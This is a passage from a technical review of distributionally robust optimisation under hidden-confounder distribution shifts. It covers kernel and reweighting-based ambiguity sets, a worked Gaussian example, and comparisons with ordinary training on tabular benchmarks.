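The candidates are functions in the kernel's space, which are weighted sums of the features. The norm ‖f‖ of such a function is the length of its weight vector (the shortest one, if several give the same function). The dual problem is to choose a constant f₀ and a function f that together lie above the loss everywhere,

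loss(z) ≤ f₀ + f(z) at every possible z,

and to make the following price as low as possible:

f₀ + the training average of f + ε‖f‖.

Any such pair gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Under a distribution Q in the ball, the average loss is at most f₀ plus the average of f. The average of f depends only on the average features, which differ from their training values by a vector of length at most ε, so it can rise by at most ε‖f‖. The harder part of the theorem is that the lowest such bound equals the worst-case risk exactly. This holds under mild conditions on a bounded domain and doesn't require knowing how steep the loss is.

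Staib and Jegelka had already studied the case in which the loss belongs to the kernel's space. One can then use the loss as f, and the worst-case risk is at most the training loss plus ε times the norm of the loss. Ordinary kernel regression instead penalises the norm of the model. The worst-case risk can be lower than this bound, because the most harmful vector of average features may not correspond to any probability distribution.

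The dual has a constraint for every z, so the solver imposes it at a finite set of points. Using only the training points can give too low a worst-case risk. In a counterexample by Zhu and colleagues, the data consist of a single point at 0, and the loss is zero within distance 1 of it. Checking the constraint only at that point gives a worst-case risk of zero, but the ball contains a distribution with half its mass at 2 and an average loss of ½. For larger problems, including neural networks, Zhu and colleagues approximate the features and update the model and f together on small batches.

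The kernel DRO experiments tested perturbed inputs. One used a least-squares problem in which an uncertain quantity altered the equations, with ten training values between −0.5 and 0.5 and a test range up to five times as wide. ERM deteriorated quickly as the range widened. A method that guards against every individual value deteriorated least but was conservative, and kernel DRO fell between the two. In the other experiment, a small neural network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones after an adversary had altered the pixels. Kernel DRO was more accurate than ERM on the altered images and lost little accuracy on clean ones, though standard adversarial training did better against large changes. The altered digits kept their original labels, so neither experiment provides much evidence about a shift that changes outcomes for the same inputs.

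### Problems with bounded kernels

The Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which makes its MMD easy to estimate but also means that the MMD barely distinguishes a large shift from a huge one. Chen, Kim and Anderson (2022) note in *Distributionally Robust Decision Making Leveraging Conditional Distributions* that the distance between two points saturates at √2.

The worked example, X = U + V and Y = X + 2U + e, shows how early this can happen. If the mean of U rises by m, every point moves by m in X and 3m in Y. For the normal distribution in the example and a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD works out as

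(2/√51) × (1 − e^(−10m²/51)),

while ERM's risk is 3 + m².

| Rise in the mean of U | MMD from training | ERM's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 3 (test B) | 0.48 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 39 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 903 |

A ball of radius 0.53 contains the distributions with rises of 6, 30 and a million. With a wider bandwidth, the MMD still levels off, but only after a larger rise. At a bandwidth of 10, test B lies at a distance of 0.73 and the MMD levels off at 1.33.

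The same property makes the worst-case risk infinite. Moving a share t of the households, however far, changes the MMD by at most √2·t, so a radius of 0.01 lets an adversary move 0.7% of households any distance. Because squared error has no upper limit, the average loss is then unbounded for any slope and any positive radius. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, explain that this happens with any ambiguity set that allows a small share of arbitrary contamination, if both the loss and the domain are unbounded. To avoid it, they learn from the data a region that holds nearly all the probability mass, confine the contamination to that region, and bound the remaining tail separately.

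Most work on kernel DRO assumes a bounded domain or restricts the loss. With a bounded domain, the worst-case risk depends heavily on the bounds. Suppose the modeller limits X and Y to between −10 and 10. At radius 0.1, an adversary can put about 7% of the mass at the corner (−10, 10), where ERM's squared error is 900, so ERM's worst-case risk is at least about 66. If the limits are −100 and 100, it is at least about 6,400. For limits of ±R, the squared error at the worst corner is R²(1 + |b|)², which is smallest at a slope of zero, so the slope is again pulled towards zero.

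### The worked example with a quadratic kernel

The quadratic kernel (z·z′)² avoids both problems because it is unbounded, so moving a household far away increases the kernel distance in proportion to the squared error it can add. This kernel compares distributions only by their averages of X², XY and Y². Those averages are enough for this model because the risk of a slope b depends only on them.

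Written out, the loss is

(Y − bX)² = b²X² − 2bXY + Y².

Its weights on the features X², √2·XY and Y² are b², −√2·b and 1, so its norm is √(b⁴ + 2b² + 1) = 1 + b². Staib and Jegelka's bound then gives

worst-case risk = MSE + ε(1 + b²).

Here the bound is exact because an actual distribution attains it. This distribution adds an independent shock s to every household, with mean zero and variance ε/(1 + b²), so that Y rises by s and X falls by bs. The average features move by exactly ε, and the error increases by s(1 + b²), so the risk rises by ε(1 + b²).

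This is ridge regression, the textbook method that adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the squared error. The training risk is 2(b − 2)² + 3, so setting the derivative to zero gives 4(b − 2) + 2εb = 0, or

b = 4/(2 + ε).

Test B raises the averages of X², XY and Y² by 9, 27 and 81. Its distance from training is √(9² + 2 × 27² + 81²) = 90, where the factor of 2 comes from the √2 in the middle feature. At that radius the slope is 4/92, or about 0.04, so the model's predictions barely depend on X. By the same calculation, test A, the pure covariate shift, is at distance 10, and test C, the shift in V, is at distance 18.

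| Test | Radius needed to contain it | Slope | Guaranteed ceiling | Actual risk | ERM's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.33 | 19.7 | 14.1 | 3 |
| B | 90 | 0.04 | 100.8 | 89.3 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 0.20 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 12 |

The guarantee holds in every case, but the model always does worse than ERM. Its risk is 14.1 even under the covariate shift, which did not raise ERM's risk. On test B, the quadratic kernel gives a lower risk bound than the Wasserstein ball that contained the test distribution (about 101 against 162), but its actual risk is slightly higher (89 against 84).

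As with the Wasserstein ball, the cause is that the kernel ball also guards against shocks that no change in U could produce. At ERM's slope of 2, the worst distribution at radius 90 adds 90 × 5 = 450 to the risk. Test B is just as far from the training distribution but adds only 9(3 − 2)² = 9.

As with the Wasserstein ball, a small radius helps on test C, where a radius of about 1.4 is best, but every positive radius worsens performance on test B.

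In the earlier variant where the confounder's effect on Y is −1, the kernel ball gives the best slope for the shifted data. In this variant Y = V + e, so U has no overall effect on Y. Raising the mean of U by 3 adds 9 to the average of X² and leaves the other two averages unchanged, so a radius of 9 contains the shift. The penalised risk is 2 − 2b + 2b² + 9(1 + b²), which is lowest at b = 1/11. The same slope minimises the risk on the shifted data, where it gives 1.9 against ERM's 3.75. Ridge regression works here because the shift only spreads X out, as measurement noise would, and ridge regression is the right way to handle noise in X.

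A kernel could in principle also have the right geometry for the original example if it penalised (3 − b)² instead of 1 + b². *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (2021) proposes a similar idea for future work, using kernels that describe real-world interventions and distances estimated from data to protect against causal shifts. The ratio of 3 to 1 would still have to come from outside knowledge.

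### Guarantees that assume the shift is known

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistical guarantees do not directly apply once the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Zeng and Lam prove one that does. They set the radius to the true MMD between the training and test distributions plus an allowance for sampling error. With high probability, the robust model's risk on the test distribution then exceeds the best achievable risk by at most

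2 × the radius × the norm of the best test model's loss.

The theorem therefore takes the size of the shift as given, and the training data do not reveal it.

The bound can also be very loose. The theorem assumes a bounded kernel and a bounded domain, but its argument carries over to the quadratic kernel in the example. The best slope on test B is 31/11, so the norm of its loss is 1 + (31/11)², or about 8.94, and the bound is 2 × 90 × 8.94, or about 1,610. The robust model's actual excess risk is about 85, and ERM's is about 7.

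Zeng and Lam argue that DRO has a potentially significant advantage under large shifts, because their bound multiplies the shift by the loss norm of the best model only, while the standard bound for ERM uses the largest loss norm among all candidate models. But these are both upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound can still have the higher risk, as DRO does here. The theorem also does not cover the most common loss with the most common kernel, because polynomials such as squared error lie outside the Gaussian kernel's space. For smooth losses outside the space, they prove a substitute that assumes no distribution shift, and its error falls much more slowly as data accumulate.

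Their simulation, which has no distribution shift, shows how well kernel DRO can do in ideal conditions. With 200 samples and very noisy data, kernel DRO's expected loss was below 10⁻²⁰, while ERM's was around 10. They designed the problem so that the best decision has zero loss at every data point, and a large radius does not penalize such a decision. With a hidden confounder, however, households with identical X have different outcomes, so no model has zero loss on all of them.

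### A ball around the conditional distribution

A confounder shift harms a model by changing P(Y | X), so putting the ball around that distribution might protect better. Chen, Kim and Anderson do this for scheduling power generation, where X is the weather forecast and Y is electricity demand. For a given forecast x, they estimate the mean embedding of demand as a weighted combination of past cases, using the kernel to measure how similar each past forecast was to x.

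The method makes the ball wider where data are scarce. To measure scarcity, it adds an imaginary case at the forecast x and calculates how much weight that case would receive. When many past forecasts resemble x, this weight is small and the ball is narrow. The paper reports that its schedules were better and more robust than those from common benchmarks.

This is a sensible way to handle an unusual forecast, but a confounder shift doesn't always involve unusual inputs. Test B raises the average of Y by 3 at every value of X, including the values most common in training. The ball is narrowest at those common values, and more training data would make it even narrower.

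Widening the ball by hand would not fix this. In the example, the ball at X = x surrounds a normal distribution centred on 2x. Suppose the possible values of Y form an interval with the same centre, and the kernel depends only on the distance between outcomes. Then every upward shift in the ball has an equal downward one, so the best robust prediction remains 2x at any radius. The method therefore makes the same predictions as ERM and scores 12 on test B. This is much better than the quadratic kernel's 89 because a ball that holds X fixed cannot shrink the slope.

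These conclusions rest on theory and an invented example, because a targeted literature search found no published test of kernel DRO with a hidden confounder. Later work uses kernel-based balls for other purposes. *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) applies MMD balls to control problems, and *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses them when the statistical model is wrong and the ball must include the distribution that generated the data.

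The closest experiment uses a different kind of ambiguity set. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) minimise the loss on the worst-off subgroup of a given size, and one of their simulations includes an unmeasured confounder. The modeller has to assume how strong the confounding is. Versions of their method that allowed for some confounding had a lower worst-case loss than both ERM and a version that guarded against arbitrary confounding.

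## Is reweighting the training data enough when every value of the confounder was seen?

Reweighting can guarantee an upper bound on the test error, but it often doesn't produce a better model. If a hidden confounder takes only a few values and all of them occurred in training, a shift in the confounder makes some kinds of cases more common without creating new kinds. DRO can cover such a shift even when the confounder is unknown, but in several standard problems it returns the same model as ordinary training.

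### Sets made of weights

Unlike a Wasserstein or kernel ball, a set of reweightings can't include distributions with kinds of households that are absent from the training data. Each distribution Q in the set gives a case (x, y) the weight r(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y), where p is the training density and q is the density under Q. A weight of 5 means that such cases are five times as common under Q as in the training distribution.

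An f-divergence ball limits how uneven the weights r are. The modeller picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the ball contains every distribution Q for which the training average of f(r) is at most the radius. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the worst-case risk when no case's weight may exceed 1/α. The worst-case weighting gives weight 1/α to the fraction α of cases with the highest losses and zero to the rest, so CVaR is the average loss over those cases. Group DRO gives every case in a group the same weight but doesn't limit how weight is divided among groups, so its worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss.

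### Why the test distribution is a reweighting

Suppose that P(X, Y | U) stays fixed while the distribution of U changes from P(U) to Q(U). Both the training and the test density are averages of P(X, Y | U), and dividing one by the other gives

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = Σ P(U = u | x, y) · Q(U = u)/P(U = u), summed over the values u.

The weight on each case is therefore an average of the ratios Q(u)/P(u), so it cannot exceed the largest ratio. If no value of U becomes more than five times as common, neither does any combination of X and Y. Averaging the ratios also cannot increase an f-divergence, because f is convex, so an f-divergence ball large enough to contain the shift in U also contains the shift in the recorded data.

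Suppose U is 0 or 1, and P(U = 1) rises from 0.1 in training to 0.5 in the test. A classifier's error rate is 0.6 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0, so its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 in training and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 in the test. The ratios of test to training probability are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for U = 1 and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for U = 0. Neither exceeds 1/0.20 = 5, so CVaR at 20% covers the shift. The worst 20% of training cases are the 15% that the classifier gets wrong and another 5% that it gets right, which guarantees a test error rate of at most 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

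| Set | Size certain to contain the test distribution | Ceiling on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Worst 20% of cases | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared ball | Radius 1.78 | 0.63 |
| KL ball | Radius 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group DRO, if U were recorded | Any mix of the two groups | 0.60 |
| Mixes of the two groups with weights of at most 5 | P(U = 1) up to 0.5 | 0.35 |

All of the upper bounds hold, and the first three can be computed without observing U. Those three are loose because their uncertainty sets include distributions that put extra weight on the cases the classifier gets wrong, whereas a shift toward U = 1 increases the weight of every case with U = 1 by the same factor, whether or not the classifier gets it right.

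The modeller still has to guess how far P(U) might move. If P(U = 1) rose to 0.9 instead, the largest ratio would be 9 and the CVaR ceiling would be 1, which rules nothing out.

### The same classifier as ordinary training

DRO selects the model with the lowest ceiling. Suppose a second classifier has an error rate of 0.2 at both values of U. Its error rate is higher than the first classifier's in training (0.2 against 0.15) but much lower in the test (0.2 against 0.35). CVaR at 20% gives the second classifier a ceiling of 0.2/0.2 = 1, so DRO selects the first, as ordinary training does. The KL and chi-squared balls in the table lead to the same choice. If U were recorded, group DRO would select the second, because its worst group has an error rate of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

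Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this happens in general. When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the most harmful weights depend only on the number of mistakes. A classifier with a lower training error therefore always has a lower worst-case error in an f-divergence ball, unless both worst-case errors are 1.

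In practice, people train classifiers with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, robust training with the common losses still produces the classifier that is best for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. The resulting classifier is more sensitive to outliers and is still fitted to the training distribution.

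They are more hopeful about regression, where training and testing use the same loss and a steeper loss could give real robustness, depending on the data.

### The same slope in the worked example

In the worked example, X = U + V and Y = X + 2U + e, all three sources are normal, and the error Y − bX is normal with mean zero for every slope b. Its variance is the training risk, MSE = 2(b − 2)² + 3. The squared error is therefore MSE × Z², where Z is a standard normal variable, and any reweighting gives

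reweighted risk = MSE × (the reweighted average of Z²).

The ball limits how uneven the weights are, and that limit has nothing to do with b. (Varying the weights among cases with the same error doesn't raise the risk, so only their dependence on Z matters.) The largest possible average of Z² is thus the same number c for every slope:

worst-case risk = c × MSE.

For CVaR at 20%, c is about 3.25. For a KL ball of radius δ, c is the solution above 1 of c − 1 − ln c = 2δ. Multiplying the training risk by c doesn't change which slope minimizes it, so every f-divergence or CVaR ball with a finite worst case gives b = 2, the ERM slope. Adding an intercept would not help, because the example is symmetric around zero and the robust intercept is also zero.

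In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) proves a similar fixed-multiple result for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution. His result applies only to the part of the error that recorded environments explain.

On test B, where the mean of U rises from 0 to 3, the reweighted model therefore scores 12, the same as ERM. A larger ball raises the ceiling but doesn't change the model. The KL divergence of test B from the training distribution is 3.75. With that radius, c is about 10.9 and the ceiling is about 33. The ball then contains test B and the guarantee holds, but DRO still returns a slope of 2, when a slope of 31/11 would have scored 4.6. Unlike the Wasserstein and quadratic-kernel balls that contained test B, the KL ball doesn't make the model worse than ERM.

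CVaR can't cover test B at any level. The training distribution gives positive density to every value of U, but the ratio of test to training density is exp(3u − 4.5), which grows without limit as u increases. For a continuous confounder, the ratio must therefore have an upper bound, even when training covered every value.

### Groups that track the confounder

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting the weights differ between any two cases. They instead divide the data into latent categories, assume that only the categories' shares change between training and test, and give all cases in a category the same weight. If the categories are the values of U, this change in shares is the confounder shift assumed here.

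Group DRO would work in the Gaussian example if U were recorded and each value of U from −3 to 3 were a group. The risk at U = u is (3 − b)²u² + (1 − b)² + 1, so it is highest in the groups U = −3 and U = 3. Group DRO therefore minimises 9(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1, which gives b = 2.8. The risk on test B is then about 4.6, almost the lowest that any slope can achieve.

But U is unrecorded. Hu and colleagues leave the grouping to the user and suggest the time or place of collection, assuming that data from the same situation will shift together. This can fail badly if the groups are only weakly related to U. In the classifier example, suppose the training data come from two equally large regions where P(U = 1) is 0.05 and 0.15, and the regions differ in no other way. Any mix of them has P(U = 1) between those two values. The highest error Group DRO considers for the first classifier is then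 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.175, half its actual test error of 0.35.

Noise can also make group DRO focus on the wrong group. As Londschien points out, a group's squared-error risk is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors. A group with unusually noisy outcomes can therefore have the highest risk even if its average error is zero, and group DRO will concentrate on it without becoming more robust to a shift.

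Another option is to infer the groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) start with a model trained on many tables. Within each outcome class, they cluster the training cases by the model's internal representations, then apply group DRO to the clusters. Their simulation shows why rare groups matter. Two groups made up 90% of the training data and two others made up 10%. The original model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was about 31% in the worst one.

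The method improved worst-group accuracy on public benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues measured this on groups defined by a recorded attribute and the outcome. The results are decent evidence that clusters can substitute for missing group labels, but weaker evidence that they can substitute for a variable nobody measured. In the Gaussian example, there would be no clusters to find because X and Y follow a single joint normal distribution.

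### Values that training never included

None of these guarantees hold if the test data contain a new value of U, because the denominator of Q(u)/P(u) is then zero. Prashant and colleagues fit a separate expert model for each value of a discrete confounder, and they explicitly assume that every test value also occurred in training. A new drone maker satisfies this assumption if its workmanship falls within the range of the existing makers, but not if it is worse than all of them.

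We can't tell how the classifier performs at the new value, U = 2, by reweighting the training data. If every test case had U = 2 and the error rate there were 0.9, the test error would exceed the CVaR ceiling of 0.75. The ceiling could still hold if the new cases resembled a mix of old ones, but we can't confirm that from the training data.

### Reweighting only the inputs, or only the outcomes

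Reweighting X and Y jointly tends to pick out cases that are merely noisy. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* avoids this with marginal DRO, which reweights X and holds P(Y | X) fixed. Marginal DRO averages the loss over Y at each value of X, then takes the CVaR of those averages.

The paper's illustration fits a line through the origin to data where Y is |X|, plus noise when X is positive. Only 15% of the points have negative X. ERM fits the majority with a slope of 1, and its average absolute error is 1 for negative X and about 0.8 for positive X. A slope near 0 would make the two errors about equal. Joint DRO mostly gives extra weight to noisy points with positive X, which no line could predict well. Marginal DRO averages out the noise, so it also gives weight to points with negative X.

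A confounder shift violates the assumption that makes this possible. In the Gaussian example, the average squared error at X = x is 3 + (b − 2)²x². This is minimized at b = 2 for every x, so marginal DRO returns the ERM slope and an upper bound of 3 on the risk, for any α. The risk is indeed 3 on test A, which is a pure covariate shift. On test B, P(Y | X) shifts up by 3 at every x, and the risk is 12, four times the bound.

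The paper's extension for hidden confounding allows the expected loss at a given X to change by at most δ once U is also known. Setting δ = 0 gives marginal DRO, and letting δ grow without limit gives joint DRO. In the Gaussian example, both extremes return the slope b = 2. No finite δ is valid in that example, because at b = 2 the expected loss given X and U is (2U − X)² + 1, which is unbounded.

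In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) instead allow almost any change in the distribution of X, provided that the test distribution still covers the training inputs, and bound the ratio of the test to the training version of P(Y | X) between 1/Γ and Γ. This suits a discrete confounder. With the ratios of 0.56 and 5 from the classifier example, P(Y | X) can change by a factor of at most 5/0.56 ≈ 9.

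The paper's example shows why it helps to separate the two distributions. X is 1 in three quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome is 10 or −10 when X = 1 and 4 or −4 when X = 0, and in both groups the positive value has probability 2/3. ERM predicts 3.33 for X = 1 and 1.33 for X = 0. An analyst who suspects that the sample contains too many positive outcomes should shrink both predictions, and with Γ = 1.5 the conditional method shrinks both to zero. Joint reweighting with the same limits puts its extra weight on X = 1, where all the larger errors occur. It reduces the prediction for X = 1 to 1.0 but leaves the prediction for X = 0 at 1.33, so it doesn't protect that group.

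On test B, however, the method of Sahoo and colleagues also gives the ERM predictions because its set, like the kernel ball around P(Y | X), treats upward and downward changes in the outcome alike.

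## How have distributionally robust methods done on real data whose outcomes shift?

On real tabular data, distributionally robust methods have mostly failed to beat ordinary training. Some have raised accuracy for the worst-off group, but they have usually lowered average accuracy. The largest gains have come from methods that first look for groups in the training data. Methods that simply guard against all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution have achieved much less. Nobody recorded what caused the shifts in these comparisons, so the results don't show how distributionally robust methods handle confounder shifts in particular.

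### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a testbed of naturally occurring shifts in tabular data, with five datasets and 86,000 model configurations. The same team extended it to eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, and 45 methods in the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of shift, and robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones.

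When Wang and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the type of model (such as LightGBM, which is tree-based) and the method of choosing its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. So a study that compares DRO on a neural network with ERM on a good tree model may mostly measure the difference between neural networks and trees.

That problem affects TableShift, the benchmark that includes the food-stamp task. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on its 15 tasks. The DRO methods were chi-squared DRO, CVaR DRO and group DRO, and all of them trained neural networks. Group DRO used either domains (such as regions) or outcome classes as its groups. The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The loss ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to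 34.49 points for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. This selection should, if anything, have favoured the alternatives to ordinary models, but none of them consistently did better.

The robust methods could narrow the gap between training-domain and test-domain accuracy, but they lost accuracy in the training domains. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that falls from 80% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 80%, but is less accurate in both domains. Gardner and colleagues also found that training-domain accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variance in test accuracy. The training method could still matter, because most of that variance may lie between very different tasks, and the remaining 1% could include a difference of a percentage point or two between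 methods.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) included Wasserstein, KL, chi-squared, CVaR and a combined "unified" DRO among the baselines in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They used US census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000, had changed address or had public health insurance. For each task, they trained on one state and tested on another, using 2,550 pairs of states.

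Their own proposal was to write out each person's record as text, turn the text into a list of numbers with a language model, and train a small neural network on those numbers. The language model might know something about jobs or places that the table leaves out. Among the pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point, this approach won 85% on income, 78% on address changes and 45% on insurance. All its rivals together, including the tree models and the five kinds of DRO, therefore won at most 15%, 22% and 55%. (A count of wins doesn't say how far behind DRO finished.)

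Refitting the small network on 32 labelled people from the test state raised its shares of wins to 86%, 86% and 56%. On the insurance task, refitting improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 worst. A few labels from the test state helped most where P(Y | X) had changed most.

Newer models have since overtaken some of the baselines in these studies. For example, Zeng and colleagues could give TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables, only 1,024 training cases, while the current version can take tens of thousands.

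### Results from October 2026

Kim and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, using five main datasets on income, bank deposits, credit-card default, online purchases and the length of taxi rides. For each recorded attribute they evaluate, such as sex, they divide the test cases into four groups by attribute and outcome, so that women with high incomes form one group. They report the average and the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

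Mean group accuracy and worst-group accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. About 85% of the online shopping sessions end without a purchase, so a model that always predicts "no purchase" is right about 85% of the time, but its mean group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Kim and colleagues also used census income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. In three settings they trained and tested within one state, and in three others they trained on one state and tested on another. Each entry below gives mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

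| Training method | Five datasets | Within a state | Across states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.1 / 44.7 | 77.9 / 63.7 | 77.2 / 62.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0 / 47.8 | 75.9 / 65.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 69.1 / 45.6 | 76.1 / 66.4 | 73.6 / 60.9 |
| KL DRO | 69.0 / 43.2 | 76.7 / 65.0 | 74.8 / 61.2 |

On the five datasets, chi-squared DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 3 points and lowered mean group accuracy by about 2. It raised worst-group accuracy on four of the five, including the taxi data, where it lowered mean group accuracy by 7 points. All three kinds of DRO raised worst-group accuracy within a state. Across states, where P(Y | X) was more likely to change, all three did worse than ERM on both measures. Their worst-group accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points lower, a small difference given the variation between repeated runs. Their mean group accuracy was 2.4 to 3.8 points lower,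 which is well outside that variation.

Kim and colleagues took the DRO figures from a 2025 paper by Yunze Tong and colleagues but ran ERM themselves, using that paper's network design and settings. They kept the version of the ERM network with the highest validation accuracy. Differences in tuning between the two teams could account for some of the gap between DRO and ERM.

Kim and colleagues' own method did much better. TabPFN predicts by comparing a new case with labelled training cases, giving some more attention than others. The method applies group DRO to the inferred clusters but adjusts only a small network that controls this attention, about 0.016% of the model's parameters. In their simulation, the share of a typical rare-group test case's attention that went to training cases from the same group rose from 23% before the adjustment to 56% afterwards.

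On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% for unadjusted TabPFN to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. Adjusting the same small network with the ordinary average loss left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%. The improvement therefore came from the group objective and a matching selection rule, which kept the version that did best on its worst validation cluster.

Part of the gain may come from giving rare outcomes more weight, since every cluster lies within one outcome class. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned TabPFN with equal total weight on the two outcomes, and worst-group accuracy reached only 48.4%. But this control updated the whole model with a learning rate a thousand times smaller, so I don't think it settles the question.

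The result also depends on the clusters. With eight clusters per outcome class instead of two, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.4%. Across states, the method raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 68.3%, but for the shift from Massachusetts to Michigan, accuracy on the worst group fell from 71.9% to 66.4%. Using the true groups instead of clusters gave 76.4% for that pair. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not have matched the groups used to evaluate the model.

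A second version of their method guards against changes in P(Y | X) more directly. It divides the training cases into subsets, has TabPFN predict outcomes from each subset alone, and treats every mixture of those predictions as a possible P(Y | X). Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.9% across states, the highest among methods that did not use true group labels. If a hidden confounder is distributed differently across the subsets, the mixtures could resemble a confounder shift, but the experiment did not test this.

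This second version also lets each case's internal representation move within a Wasserstein ball, but this made almost no difference. Worst-group validation accuracy on the income data stayed at about 70.4% as the radius went from 0 to 1. There is less evidence on Wasserstein balls than on reweighting, and neither TableShift nor the table above includes a Wasserstein or kernel ball. Computing time may be one reason. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, notes that exact solutions for popular kinds of Wasserstein DRO are often slow to compute even for linear models.

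### How tuning affects the comparison

DRO with a radius of zero is ERM, and tuning the radius on validation data from the training environment can select a value close to zero, as it does in the worked example. A benchmark that tunes this way may find that DRO and ERM perform about equally because the tuned DRO is nearly the same as ERM. This may have happened in TableShift, since Gardner and colleagues assume that the modeller knows nothing about the test domain.

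Zeng and colleagues instead chose settings with 32 labelled people from the test state. This removes the bias towards the training environment, but 32 is a small sample. It would be enough to pick the better model in test C of the worked example, where the variance of V rises. In that test, the errors of ERM and of the Wasserstein model with radius 0.5 have variances of 12 and 6.02 and a covariance of 7.83. The difference between their squared errors has a mean of about 6 and a variance of 2 × 12² + 2 × 6.02² − 4 × 7.83² ≈ 115. With 32 cases the standard error is √(115/32), or about 1.9, so the Wasserstein model would nearly always have the lower mean squared error.

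Real classifiers usually differ by less. If two of them disagree about one person in ten, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy over 32 people is roughly √(0.1/32), or 5.6 percentage points, so an advantage of 2 points would often go unnoticed. Zeng and colleagues also found, for their own networks, that choosing settings with half of the 64 labelled cases and refitting on the other half clearly beat choosing settings with all 64 on two of the three tasks.

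Kim and colleagues avoid the tuning problem in one test by reporting every radius they tried. They adjusted TabPFN's small attention network with chi-squared DRO and varied a parameter α, where α = 1 gives the ordinary average loss and lower values allow more weight on cases with high losses. On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, 47.2% at 0.6, and between 37.1% and 37.8% at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. On the census data, it was 65.3% at α = 1 and lower at every other value. Even choosing α by these test averages would have led to ordinary training.

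### Average accuracy or the worst case?

Many of these comparisons are arguably unfair to DRO because they measure average accuracy, while DRO is designed to limit the damage in the worst case.

Kim and colleagues prove a result that supports the objection. If the groups stay the same and only their shares change, the model's risk changes by at most the total share that moves between groups times the difference between the highest and lowest group risks. In the earlier classifier example, a share of 0.4 moves to the group with U = 1, and the error rates of 0.6 and 0.1 differ by 0.5. The error rate rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, from 0.15 to 0.35. A model with equal risk in every group would have the same risk after such a shift, so it can be worth giving up some average accuracy to make the group risks more equal.

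By this standard, the 3-point gain for chi-squared DRO on the five datasets counts in its favour. But the gain did not carry over to new states, where the groups may have changed, and the same kind of DRO worsened results for the worst group when used with TabPFN. Kim and colleagues conclude that putting extra weight on high-loss cases may not be enough, which fits the earlier finding that such weight often goes to cases that are merely noisy.

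Worst-group accuracy also does not quite measure what DRO is designed to limit, which is the worst loss over a whole set of distributions. A more direct test would be to train each method on one state, measure its loss in each of the others, and compare the methods by their highest loss. Zeng and colleagues' data would suit this well because they include 50 test states for each training state.

### Did a hidden confounder cause these shifts?

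Zeng and colleagues attribute changes in P(Y | X) to missing variables and hidden confounders. Reddy and colleagues go further, attributing ERM's success to hidden confounding. Other critics blame badly specified benchmarks. The comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because a confounder shift is only one possible cause of a change in P(Y | X).

P(Y | X) can also change when an unrecorded attribute is equally common in training and test data but its link to the outcome differs. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, such an attribute matches the outcome in 90% of training cases and 50% of test cases.

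For the census data, Zeng and colleagues split a model's loss of performance in a new state into a part due to shifts in X and a part due to shifts in Y given X. This split doesn't identify what caused the shifts. In the worked example, tests B and C both change P(Y | X), but only test B shifts the confounder. Wasserstein DRO with radius 0.5 does worse than ERM on test B and better on test C. The same method could therefore do better than ERM on one benchmark of P(Y | X) shifts and worse on another.

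## Can data from several environments show which shifts to guard against?

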